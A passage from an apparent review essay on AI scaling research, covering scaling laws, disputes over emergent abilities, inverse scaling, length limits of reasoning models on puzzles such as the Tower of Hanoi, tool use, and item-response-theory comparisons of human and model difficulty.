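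Kaplan and colleagues also found that a model's shape hardly affected its loss. The loss of a model with six wide layers was within 3% of that of a model with 48 narrower layers. But according to the theorems on depth, the six-layer model can track far fewer swaps of the cups before it answers. Two models can therefore have almost the same average loss but very different limits on a particular kind of problem.

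The 2020 formula has no lower limit, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero. Later researchers usually add a floor, L∞, for the part of text that no model can predict:

L = L∞ + A × C^−α

When the equation includes a floor, only the part of the loss above the floor shrinks as computing power grows. If the loss is 3 and the floor is 1.8, no amount of computing power will halve the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats this equation as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem, because different experiments give different slopes. Nearly all studies still find the old exponent of about 0.05 when they leave out the floor, according to a survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026).

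The advice on how to spend computing power did not hold up as well. For a budget ten times larger, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model about 5.4 times as large and using only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow at the same rate, about 3.2 times each. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduced the earlier result and traced the disagreement to details of method, such as which parameters to count. Developers had already trained several large models, including GPT-3, on too little data for their size, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) recount in *Small-Scale Experiments*. Some early measurements of what large models could do therefore come from undertrained models.

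Lourie, Cho and colleagues also showed that it is hard to compare models of different sizes fairly using a fixed training recipe. Before training, developers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the parameters. When the researchers tried only 4 combinations of settings for each model size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 combinations a law appeared, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models were the most sensitive to the choice of settings, with 7.9% of combinations coming close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A recipe that suits a large model may therefore handicap a small one, which would make the benefit of size look larger than it is.

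### Why a lower loss does not settle which problems a model solves

A small fall in loss can accompany a large gain in ability. OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and the larger used about 13 times as much computing power. Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives a 12% lower loss for that increase. Yet *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, reports a significant jump in arithmetic accuracy from the smaller model to the larger. The larger model usually got three-digit sums right, along with a significant fraction of four- and five-digit sums.

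A model's loss can fall substantially without changing its score. In *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, Marín (2025) tested two older model families, OPT and Pythia, on mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. From the smallest OPT model to the largest, which is 240 times larger, loss on these questions fell by 31% while accuracy stayed at about 20%. On arithmetic problems, loss fell by a similar amount but accuracy rose from 2.4% to 31%.

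The larger models may have learned more about what an answer looks like without learning any mathematics. This is a simpler explanation than Marín's, which was that the models had learned to give wrong answers confidently. The loss fell from 3.1 to 2.1. If this is the loss on the answer alone, in the natural-logarithm units that most software uses, the typical probability of the correct answer rose from about 5% to 12%. Both are below the 25% that a model would assign to the correct answer if it knew only to answer with one of the four letters and chose among them evenly.

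The experiment is weak evidence for a ceiling. Accuracy below the 25% that guessing would achieve suggests a problem with the test, and elsewhere the paper reports 44% and 50% on MMLU for two of the same models. Marín also ran the experiments in January 2024, on models that were already old. The experiments do show that researchers need to measure accuracy directly rather than infer it from the loss.

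### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which a score stayed near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rose sharply. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while the largest ones did much better. Some methods also helped only large models. For example, asking for a chain of thought improved answers to mathematical word problems only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters.

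Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, offers good evidence that people misjudge what makes a task hard for a machine. When shown one example first, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. The GPT-3 team suspected the model's design, which reads text only from left to right, or its training objective, and suggested a model of similar size that reads in both directions. But Google's PaLM, which also reads from left to right, improved significantly between its 62-billion-parameter and 540-billion-parameter versions and rose above chance, though that is still far from mastering the task. Even the team that built GPT-3 had recommended targeted work on a difficulty that more scale was enough to reduce.

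Wei and colleagues noted that better data can make an ability appear in a smaller model, and they did not claim that each ability has a fixed threshold. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, passed the same mark on MMLU as Gopher, which had 280 billion and was trained with similar computing power.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo answered in 2023 that the suddenness may come from the scoring. In the words that *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes from them, "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities". Suppose that a test gives credit for a ten-token answer only if every token is correct. If errors are independent, the formula pⁿ then gives these scores:

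| Accuracy per token | Fully correct ten-token answers |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

From the first row to the last, accuracy per token rises by less than a quarter, while the score on the test rises more than eightfold. With a longer answer, the score stays near zero for longer and then rises more steeply. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) reports that when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the arithmetic answers of GPT models by how many tokens would have to change to make them correct, the jump in scores disappeared. They also produced similar jumps in vision tasks by choosing a suitable score.

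The scoring explanation fits long answers well but multiple-choice questions less well, because the model only has to pick one option. Wei and colleagues had already considered it and called it incomplete for this reason. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved in small models whose scores were still flat, but they could not tell from this at what size the scores would start to rise.

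Later experiments found jumps that remain when the scoring is continuous. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared three scores on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam: accuracy, the probability given to the correct answer, and the squared error of the probabilities. All three improved abruptly once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports on models trained on addition from different random starting points. The models still fell into two groups when scored by a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the correct answer. On such tasks, a model either learns a working procedure or does not, and a larger model may simply be more likely to learn one.

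Depth can also produce a real threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, and presents it as a strong counterexample to Schaeffer and colleagues. The result shows that not every threshold comes from the scoring. But the task is artificial, and the result alone doesn't show whether a lack of layers caused any of the jumps that Wei and colleagues collected.

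*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. Part of the dispute is about what to count as an ability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a right-or-wrong score but improves smoothly on a fine-grained one. The right-or-wrong score measures what matters to a user who needs a correct sum, because an answer with four of its five digits right is useless to them. The fine-grained score is more useful to a developer trying to predict what the next model will do, since it can show progress before any answer is fully correct.

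Neither side's evidence shows that scaling will eventually solve a given hard problem. If the jumps are real, a score that has stayed flat may or may not rise in larger models. If the jumps come from the scoring, a developer still needs to know how far the accuracy per token will rise to predict this.

### Sorting problems by difficulty

An average score can also mislead because it mixes easy and hard problems. The best-known attempt to separate them is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of its performance on HumanEval, a collection of short programming tasks. It based them on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups according to how well smaller models had done on them.

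The predictions rested on the pass rate, which is the chance that a model's program for a problem is correct. OpenAI found that, averaged over a set of problems, the logarithm of the pass rate followed an approximate power law:

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^−k

Suppose that the negative natural logarithm of the pass rate on one problem falls from 4 to 2 and then to 1 as computing power grows by the same factor each time. The pass rate then rises from about 2% to 14% and then 37%. The underlying trend is regular, since the logarithm halves at each step, but the increase might surprise someone who looked only at the pass rates.

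OpenAI published the curve for the third-easiest bucket of programming problems, where its prediction was very accurate. It reported that its predictions for the other five buckets were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. OpenAI could forecast this useful ability without understanding why some programming problems are harder than others, because it could rank them by how often smaller models failed.

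OpenAI's forecast of pass rates on HumanEval covered only problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts, because very low pass rates take too many attempts to estimate. OpenAI suspected that the power law held for all of HumanEval, but it did not test this on the problems it left out. The forecast therefore supports scaling for problems that small models sometimes solve, but it is little evidence about problems they never solve, which are the ones that critics of scaling have in mind.

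In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) tested 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks, including MMLU (14,042 questions). They used a score that can improve even while the model's answer is still wrong. For each question they calculated −(p − 1)², where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct option out of those offered. A perfect answer scores 0, and an even guess among four options scores about −0.56. They then sorted the questions by the scores of models below the point where performance suddenly improves.

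Wu and Lo found that as models grew, performance on hard questions got worse and then better, in a U shape, while performance on easy questions improved, got worse, and then improved steadily. Below the point of sudden improvement, the two trends roughly cancelled out, so the overall score looked flat. It rose sharply once performance was improving on both. Their results also bear on the scoring dispute, because the jump disappeared under their smoother score on a set of questions in Persian but remained on MMLU and arithmetic.

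Wu and Lo then tried to predict the sharp rise from the smaller models alone. They fitted one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, extended both, and averaged them. On MMLU, this predicted a rise that a standard S-shaped curve missed. However, they used the accuracy of all the models to find the point of sudden improvement, which then determined which models counted as small. A developer with only the small models would not know that point. Their method also extends a fifth-degree polynomial beyond the data, which can produce large errors, although the errors in the two curves partly cancelled out on the tasks they show.

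Another reason to be careful with the two curves is that the 56 models come from many families, so they differ in data and design as well as size. Sorting the questions by difficulty may also create part of the pattern. A very small model guesses almost evenly, so a question can end up in the hardest group only if somewhat larger models did worse than guessing on it. Accuracy on those questions is then likely to recover somewhat in still larger models, even if scale has no special effect on hard questions.

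"Hard" here means only that the small models did badly. One of the hardest questions is which way heat doesn't flow, and the small models tended to choose the answer that would be right without the word "doesn't". One of the easiest is what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. Few people would know the answer, 90%, but it was listed first, and small models may have favoured the first option.

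### Tasks on which larger models did worse

The question about heat is an example of inverse scaling, in which performance falls as models grow. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find such tasks, and McKenzie and colleagues described the results in 2023. One of the tasks, NeQA, adds a negation to ordinary multiple-choice questions. Very small models guessed. Larger models could answer the original questions but overlooked the negation, so they scored below chance.

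Wu and Lo report another group's 2023 explanation for why models can get worse at a task as they grow. The task may contain an easier "distractor" task, such as answering the question without its negation. On this account, models learn the distractor first, which lowers their performance until further scaling makes them capable enough to do the real task.

This happened in at least one of the contest's best-known tasks, Hindsight Neglect, which asks a model to judge whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, regardless of whether it paid off. Among smaller models, performance had fallen as size increased, but OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI gave inverse scaling as an example of abilities that remain hard to predict, and did not claim to have foreseen the reversal.

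GPT-4 reversed the downward trend, so extrapolating from earlier models would have given the wrong prediction. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from scale, because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, data or training method. One reversal also doesn't show that performance will recover on every such task.

### How well researchers can extrapolate task scores

If a future model's loss is predictable, its score on a task might be predictable from that loss. In the simplest case, the score follows a formula such as y = a × e^(cx) + b, where x measures prediction error on a chosen set of text and researchers fit a, b and c to results from smaller models. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, performance declined, rose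 and fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or rose suddenly.

The 39% figure is the share of tasks that a simple formula fits, not the share on which larger models improved. Tasks where performance stayed flat and then rose sharply counted as irregular, although scaling clearly helped. The figure matters to anyone trying to predict what a larger model will be able to do.

The trends also depended on choices that seem unimportant. To compare models trained on different collections of text, researchers have to measure every model's loss on the same text. In one comparison, models trained on the RedPajama collection seemed to improve faster at answering questions in a conversation than models trained on C4 when loss was measured on web text, but the order reversed when it was measured on program code. On a test of common sense, one research group's models improved smoothly, while the scores of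 another group's models rose and fell, apparently because of details such as the number of answer options.

Lourie, Hu and Cho described these problems as a feature of current practice that better methods might overcome. In a 2026 paper, Lourie and colleagues were more optimistic about part of the problem. They relied on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to the same pretraining loss have the same abilities, even when they differ in size and architecture. A researcher can then use small models to learn which of two designs is better, without knowing exactly what the larger version will be able to do. Predicting the loss from very small models remains unreliable, because small errors grow as the curve is extended.

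That finding probably has exceptions on problems that strictly require a certain depth. If it holds for ordinary tasks, it supports the view that general improvements in prediction bring abilities with them, whatever the design of the model. It also supports the critics' case for targeted work, because the data would largely determine which abilities come with a given loss. A developer who wants a particular ability sooner may therefore do better to change the data than the design.

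### Whether the strong claim can be proved wrong

The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish two versions of the scaling hypothesis. The weak version is that loss falls as a power law of computing power. An experiment could refute it, for example by showing that loss stops falling, but they consider it uninteresting on its own. The strong version is that new cognitive abilities will emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. They argue that nothing could refute it, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. They add that researchers lack good tests of cognitive abilities in AI systems, so it would be hard to agree that a predicted ability had appeared.

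Some of the literature on scaling makes claims that are hard to falsify. Wei and colleagues called tasks that models cannot yet do "prime candidates for future emergence". If a larger model succeeds at one of these tasks, the claim looks right, and if it fails, the model may still be too small. That explanation is sometimes correct. GPT-3's failure on the Word in Context benchmark looked like a limit of its design until the larger PaLM did better. But if every failure can be explained this way, the claim gives no reason to expect success on the next task.

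OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4 show that a claim about scaling and abilities can be testable. They named an ability, gave a number, and were on record before training ended, so they could have been proved wrong. But OpenAI tested only whether GPT-4 would get better at problems that smaller models could sometimes solve, which is much narrower than the strong version of the claim. Stating a threshold also makes the claim testable. If an ability appears below a certain pretraining loss in one series of models, researchers can predict that other models trained on the same data will have it when they reach that loss. This method, too, only works for abilities that some model already has.

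It is similarly hard to test the claim by critics of scaling that scale is not enough without work on what makes tasks hard. A model that solved hard problems without such work would refute it, but developers choose their data, and a critic can nearly always find something in the training mix that looks like targeted work. For a fair test, both sides would need to agree beforehand on the task, the score that counts as success, a limit on computing power, and which data and methods are allowed.

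## Tests in which problems are made harder step by step

A model may fail an exam question because it does not know a fact, misreads the question, or cannot carry out the solution. Researchers can separate these causes by taking one kind of problem and changing only its size. A model that reliably adds ten numbers understands the request and has some method for adding. If it fails on 200 numbers, where the same method would work, missing knowledge cannot be the reason. A program can also generate new problems of any size, which the model is unlikely to have memorised, and check the answers.

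This design mostly leaves out a large part of problem-solving, which is finding a method for an unfamiliar problem. A model that solves the small problems already has a method, so the tests mainly measure how large a problem it can solve with that method.

### An early version of the test

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on progressively larger versions of three tasks, which were multiplying whole numbers, solving logic puzzles, and choosing numbers from a list to get the highest sum without taking two neighbours. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to nearly zero on the largest. GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right.

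To test whether the models had simply lacked practice, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions with numbers of up to three digits. It became almost perfect on new questions of the sizes it had practised, but failed on larger ones. The result was the same when the training examples included the intermediate steps. It was also the same when they spent $50,000 training the model on questions and answers long after it had stopped improving on familiar sizes.

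Dziri and colleagues suggested that the models were matching fragments of calculations from their training data instead of learning the procedure. The last digit of a product, for example, depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get it right without doing the rest of the multiplication. The models picked up regularities like this, which helps explain why their wrong answers were sometimes partly right.

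The researchers concluded that language AI needed fundamental innovations to address or work around these limits. But the experiments came before developers used reinforcement learning to train models to write long chains of thought and check their own work. The experiments also don't show how the difficulty at which models fail changes as the same kind of model gets larger.

### How far a larger model gets

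*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, published by Laber, Shafi and colleagues in September 2026, measures the effect of model size more directly. They tested five models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, with 1.5, 7, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. These are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. DeepSeek made them by distillation, training smaller models on the output of a larger one, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1.

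Each model had to add a list of numbers between 0 and 100, decide whether a string of brackets was properly nested and whether a string of bits contained an even number of ones, and return the number at a given position in a list. The lists and strings had between 2 and 500 items, with 100 different problems for each task and size. A fast, simple method solves each task, and a transformer that writes out its steps can in principle carry out that method at any of these lengths.

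Laber and colleagues described the chance of success on a problem with n items as

p(n) = f + (s − f) × e^(−n/ν)

Here s is the success rate at the start of the curve and f is the floor it approaches on very long problems. With a larger scale ν, success declines more slowly, so the model can handle longer problems. The exponential shape was an assumption, but it fitted the addition results well.

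On addition, ν rose from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to about 364 for the largest, so the part of the success rate above the floor halved with every 18 additional numbers in the smallest model and every 252 in the largest. Across the family, ν grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.85).

Doubling the length a model can manage would take 2^(1/0.69), or about 2.7, times as many parameters. Ten times the length would take about 28 times as many, or roughly 2 trillion for the largest model. The estimate of 28 has considerable uncertainty, since the ends of the interval give 15 and 77.

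Laber and colleagues see these diminishing returns as a reason to doubt naive scaling, but its supporters can also take encouragement from the same results. The largest model has 47 times as many parameters as the smallest. According to the 2020 scaling law for parameters, that increase would lower the loss by only about a quarter, yet the manageable length grew 14-fold. If the floor is zero and errors are independent, the chance of a mistake fell from about 3.7% per number to 0.27%, which is the kind of gain that the formula pⁿ predicts.

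The gains were much less clear on two of the other tasks. The table gives results at the recommended setting for output randomness, from whichever of two statistical models fitted each task better.

| Task | ν, smallest model | ν, largest model | Exponent (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | 26 | 364 | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.85) |
| Finding the number at a position | 75 | 679 | 0.52 (0.19 to 0.86) |
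| Even or odd number of ones | 25 | 103 | 0.25 (−0.07 to 0.57) |
| Checking brackets | 27 | 34 | 0.07 (−0.17 to 0.30) |

The last two tasks have only two possible answers. On long bracket problems, the larger models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the smaller ones often gave no answer and scored close to zero. A statistical analysis that assumes the same accuracy floor for all the models wrongly counts this as a difference in ability, and gives an exponent of 0.69 for both tasks. With a separate floor for each model, the intervals include zero. At the other two randomness settings, the exponents are slightly higher, between 0.26 and 0.34, and some of the intervals lie just above zero. The claim that larger models can handle longer problems is therefore well supported for addition, reasonably well supported for finding a position, and only weakly supported for the other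 two tasks.

Finding a position requires only counting, but even here the trend was uneven: the 14-billion-parameter model managed much longer lists than the 32-billion-parameter one. There were only five models, and the largest was built on a different base model from the other four, so irregularities like this make it risky to extend the trend far beyond 70 billion parameters.

Larger models also did not reliably reach correct answers in fewer tokens. One possible reason is that a method takes a certain number of operations regardless of which model carries it out. Another is that training usually rewards correct answers without rewarding short ones.

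All five models were trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, which had gone through reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore measures what extra parameters add when the rest of the training is similar, which is not enough to establish the pretraining-only claim. It covers one family of distilled models working without tools. Another family might have a different exponent, and the results do not show how hard a problem must be before the strongest current models fail.

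### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known test of this kind used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, two rows of coloured pieces swap places. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

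"The Illusion of Thinking" compared versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and of DeepSeek's models with and without a long chain of thought on puzzles of increasing size, allowing up to 64,000 tokens. On the easiest puzzles, the versions without a long chain of thought did as well or better. A long chain of thought helped on harder puzzles, but beyond a certain size every version scored zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the versions with a long chain of thought began to fail at seven or eight disks.

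As the puzzles approached the breaking point, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left, so they got no benefit from the extra inference compute available to them. Estermann and Wattenhofer's *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (2025) had reported something similar a few months earlier for Tents, a logic puzzle that a program can solve in time proportional to the puzzle's size.

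The Apple paper drew wide press coverage and several replies. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so Shojaee and colleagues had scored models zero for failing to solve impossible puzzles. In a revised version, they kept only puzzles with fewer than six pairs and replied that the models mostly failed starting at three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve.

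Lawsen's other main objection was that long solutions exceed the token limit. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not 13, and some models' answers broke off with a note about avoiding excessive length. This is a good reason to ignore results for very large stacks, and Shojaee and colleagues removed everything above 12 disks. It does not explain a failure at eight disks, where the full list of moves takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that the models misjudged how many tokens they had available.

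The errors are evidence against the suggestion that models stop early to save space. A model that did so should leave a list that is correct as far as it goes, but on eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a seven-disk attempt by Qwen3-4B, a small model without a long chain of thought. Its first 22 moves were right. It then moved disk 5 onto a peg that held the smaller disk 3, made more illegal moves, and announced after move 63 that it had finished, although the puzzle needs 127. It had apparently lost track of where the disks were. *LEAD* (2026) describes a test that can distinguish losing track of the disks from choosing a bad move, by having the model write down the disks' positions after every move.

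Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution method in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and the models still failed at about the same size. This suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the method. Critics then wondered whether randomness caused the failures, since a model usually picks each token partly at random and a long list of moves offers many chances for a mistake. When Shojaee and colleagues turned the randomness off for DeepSeek-R1, its score on the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi fell from 18% to zero. On Blocks World, the collapse came at 4 blocks without randomness and at 30 with it. They concluded that randomness does not cause the collapse. But if one setting can move the point of collapse this far, that point isn't a fixed limit of the model.

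Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long answers, they asked for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and started each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often going back and forth between legal positions without making progress. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues concluded that output limits only partly explained the failures.

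River Crossing results were very different when every puzzle had a solution. Gemini solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four people, but had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat that held three. The larger puzzle is long but repetitive, because one pair can stay in the boat and take the other pairs across one at a time. This takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs and never leaves an actor without their agent. With five pairs and three seats, very few sequences work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is for a model.

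Familiarity with a puzzle may also affect whether a model can solve it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five-disk Hanoi puzzles, which take 31 moves, almost perfectly but failed at a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the internet. They added that nobody can tell from computational complexity which problems are harder for a language model without knowing its training data. This supports the counterargument that people struggle to identify a machine's hard problems in advance, even though critics of scaling often cite the paper.

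A later paper, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves. The system used separate model calls for each move, discarded answers that showed signs of being unreliable, and collected votes on the move until one answer led by a set number.

A simple calculation shows why voting works so well. Suppose a model picks the right move 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and every wrong vote goes to the same wrong move. If an answer must lead by four votes to be chosen, the chance that the wrong one wins is 1 / (1 + 99⁴), or about one in 96 million. The system would then have about a 99% chance of completing a million moves without an error. Without voting, it would have almost no chance of completing even a thousand.

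Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had blamed the earlier failures on the structure of the eight-disk puzzle, but the million-move result makes that explanation less convincing. A model can make every move that larger stacks require. The earlier failures look more like uncorrected errors, although the two experiments used different models and prompts. Researchers still had to divide the task into single moves and use millions of model calls on a puzzle that a short program can solve in about a second.

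### Puzzles that require search

Unlike the Tower of Hanoi, many practical problems, such as drawing up a timetable, have no rule that gives the next move. A solver may have to assume something, follow the consequences and go back when they lead to a contradiction. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of reasoning with 1,000 logic puzzles about people in a row of houses. Each house has attributes such as the owner's name, drink and hobby, and the clues allow exactly one arrangement. With N houses and M attributes, there are (N!)ᴹ arrangements to consider, which is 1,296 for three houses and four attributes and about 140 million billion for six of each.

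Llama-3.1-405B solved 32.6% of the puzzles overall. It solved 22.5% of those with between a thousand and a million possible arrangements, 1.5% of those with between a million and ten billion, and none with more than ten billion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model that hadn't been trained to produce a long chain of thought, and it solved 36.2% overall and 1% of the hardest group.

The reasoning models did much better. DeepSeek-R1 solved 78.7% overall and OpenAI's o1 solved 81.0%, although Lin and colleagues reported the best of three runs for o1. An earlier version, o1-preview, solved 17% of the hardest group. DeepSeek-R1 has less than twice as many parameters as Llama-3.1-405B, so size is unlikely to explain the gap. The o1 models wrote nearly ten times as many reasoning tokens as the others, and wrote more on harder puzzles. Repeated attempts helped less. The share of puzzles solved in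 at least one of 128 attempts (pass@128) still fell steeply as the puzzles became more complex.

Lin and colleagues call this decline the "curse of complexity" and see it as a sign of inherent limits in the models they tested. Their scores support a narrower conclusion, that adding parameters alone helped little on these puzzles and training models to reason at length helped a lot. This counts against the pretraining-only version of the scaling claim but is compatible with the general-method version. The scores date from early 2025, so they are better evidence of what helped than of where models fail now.

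Like satisfiability, the puzzles belong to a class called NP-complete, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every large case. This cannot explain why models failed on puzzles with six houses, which are far too small for the theoretical limit to stop a computer. Lin and colleagues were able to run an ordinary program, Z3, 32 times on every puzzle to measure how often a solver has to backtrack.

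### Whether writing a program removes the difficulty

Shojaee and colleagues did not allow their models to use tools. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen's budget was too small to run enough trials for firm statistics. Apparently, a model can write a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle even if it cannot reliably write out 255 moves itself.

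In reply, Shojaee and colleagues said that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about a model's ability to reason. They compared their test to a mathematics exam in which the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but the ban on tools limits what it can show about general problem-solving, since an engineer who uses a computer for a million repetitive steps is still solving the problem.

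Having a model write a program removes more of the difficulty in some tasks than in others. For the Tower of Hanoi, the same few lines work for any number of disks, so the computer keeps track of the disks and the model doesn't have to. A program can add a list of any length in one line, which takes far less computation than multiplying a model's parameters by 28. But if the program can't read the list directly, the model has to copy it in, and it can make a mistake copying 500 numbers.

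When a model can use a solver such as Z3 on a logic puzzle, it no longer has to search for the answer itself, but it must translate each clue into a formal condition. The puzzles in ZebraLogic have about ten clues on average. If a model translates each clue correctly 99% of the time, independently, it gets all ten right about 90% of the time, and the solver then searches the billions of possible arrangements. Errors therefore accumulate over the clues instead of over every step of the search. The solver may still take too long on much larger puzzles, and this shortcut isn't available for a research problem that nobody knows how to state precisely.

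A tool can also leave a model's reasoning mistakes in place. *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026) studied models playing a deduction game, some with an external table of the remaining possibilities. It reports that the table generally improved play, but GPT-4o-mini made incorrect deductions at a similar rate with and without it.

Using a tool also requires recognising when it applies. An essay in *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024), a collection of workshop papers, argues that a language model with reasoning tools is sufficient for true artificial intelligence. But the essay also says that developers will need to write prompts that systematically teach the model to recognise many kinds of reasoning problems. Writing such prompts is close to the targeted work on difficult tasks that critics of scaling ask for.

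Whether a model with a programming tool counts as scaling alone depends on who does this work. The pretraining-only reading excludes the tool. The general-method reading allows a tool that runs any program, because it is useful for many tasks and nobody designed it for a particular puzzle. A table of possibilities for one deduction game, or a system that divides the Tower of Hanoi into single moves, is targeted work. Lawsen's test falls in between, because the models wrote the program themselves but the prompt had told them that a program was the right approach. A stricter test would give models of several sizes the same general tool and a problem with no standard program, and let them decide how to use the tool.

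## Whether people and models find the same problems hard

The River Crossing results fit the counterargument that nobody can reliably tell in advance which problems will be hard for a machine, but they come from a single puzzle. A broader test uses hundreds or thousands of problems. People rate or attempt each one, and researchers then check whether models fail on the ones that people found hard.

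### Measuring difficulty from right and wrong answers

The simplest measure of a problem's difficulty is the share of solvers who get it wrong. This share depends on who tried the problem, so a hard problem can look easy if only strong models attempted it. Item response theory, which examiners use for tests such as university entrance exams, gets around this by estimating the difficulty of every problem and the ability of every solver together, from one table of right and wrong answers. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, a solver with ability θ solves a problem of difficulty β with probability

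P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Suppose a model has an ability of 1. It has an 88% chance of solving an easy problem with a difficulty of −1, and a 12% chance of solving a hard one with a difficulty of 3. A better model, with an ability of 2, would solve the easy problem 95% of the time and the hard one 27% of the time. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Nobody knows these values beforehand, so a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best explain the answers in the table.

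The Rasch model gives each problem a single difficulty for every solver in the table. Fitting it separately to students and to language models produces two difficulty rankings of the same problems, which researchers can compare using Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If both sets of difficulty scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.4 means that the harder of two random problems for people is also the harder one for models about 64% of the time. At 0.9, this rises to about 86%.

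### Human measures and models' failures

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) made the comparison with an unusually large number of models in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They collected results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public record of test scores, for six datasets of science, mathematics and reasoning questions. Between 4,354 and 5,870 models had answered each dataset. They fitted the Rasch model to the answers and compared the resulting difficulties with measures people often use, such as the length of the question or answer, the number of reasoning steps and the school grade. For ARC, a set of school science questions, they also had experts' ratings.

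Most of the correlations were weak. The highest were 0.56 for answer length on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Neither measure was consistent across benchmarks. The number of steps had a correlation of −0.08 on MATH, and answer length had one of −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Kordi and colleagues concluded that what makes a task hard for language models differs from what people consider a hard question.

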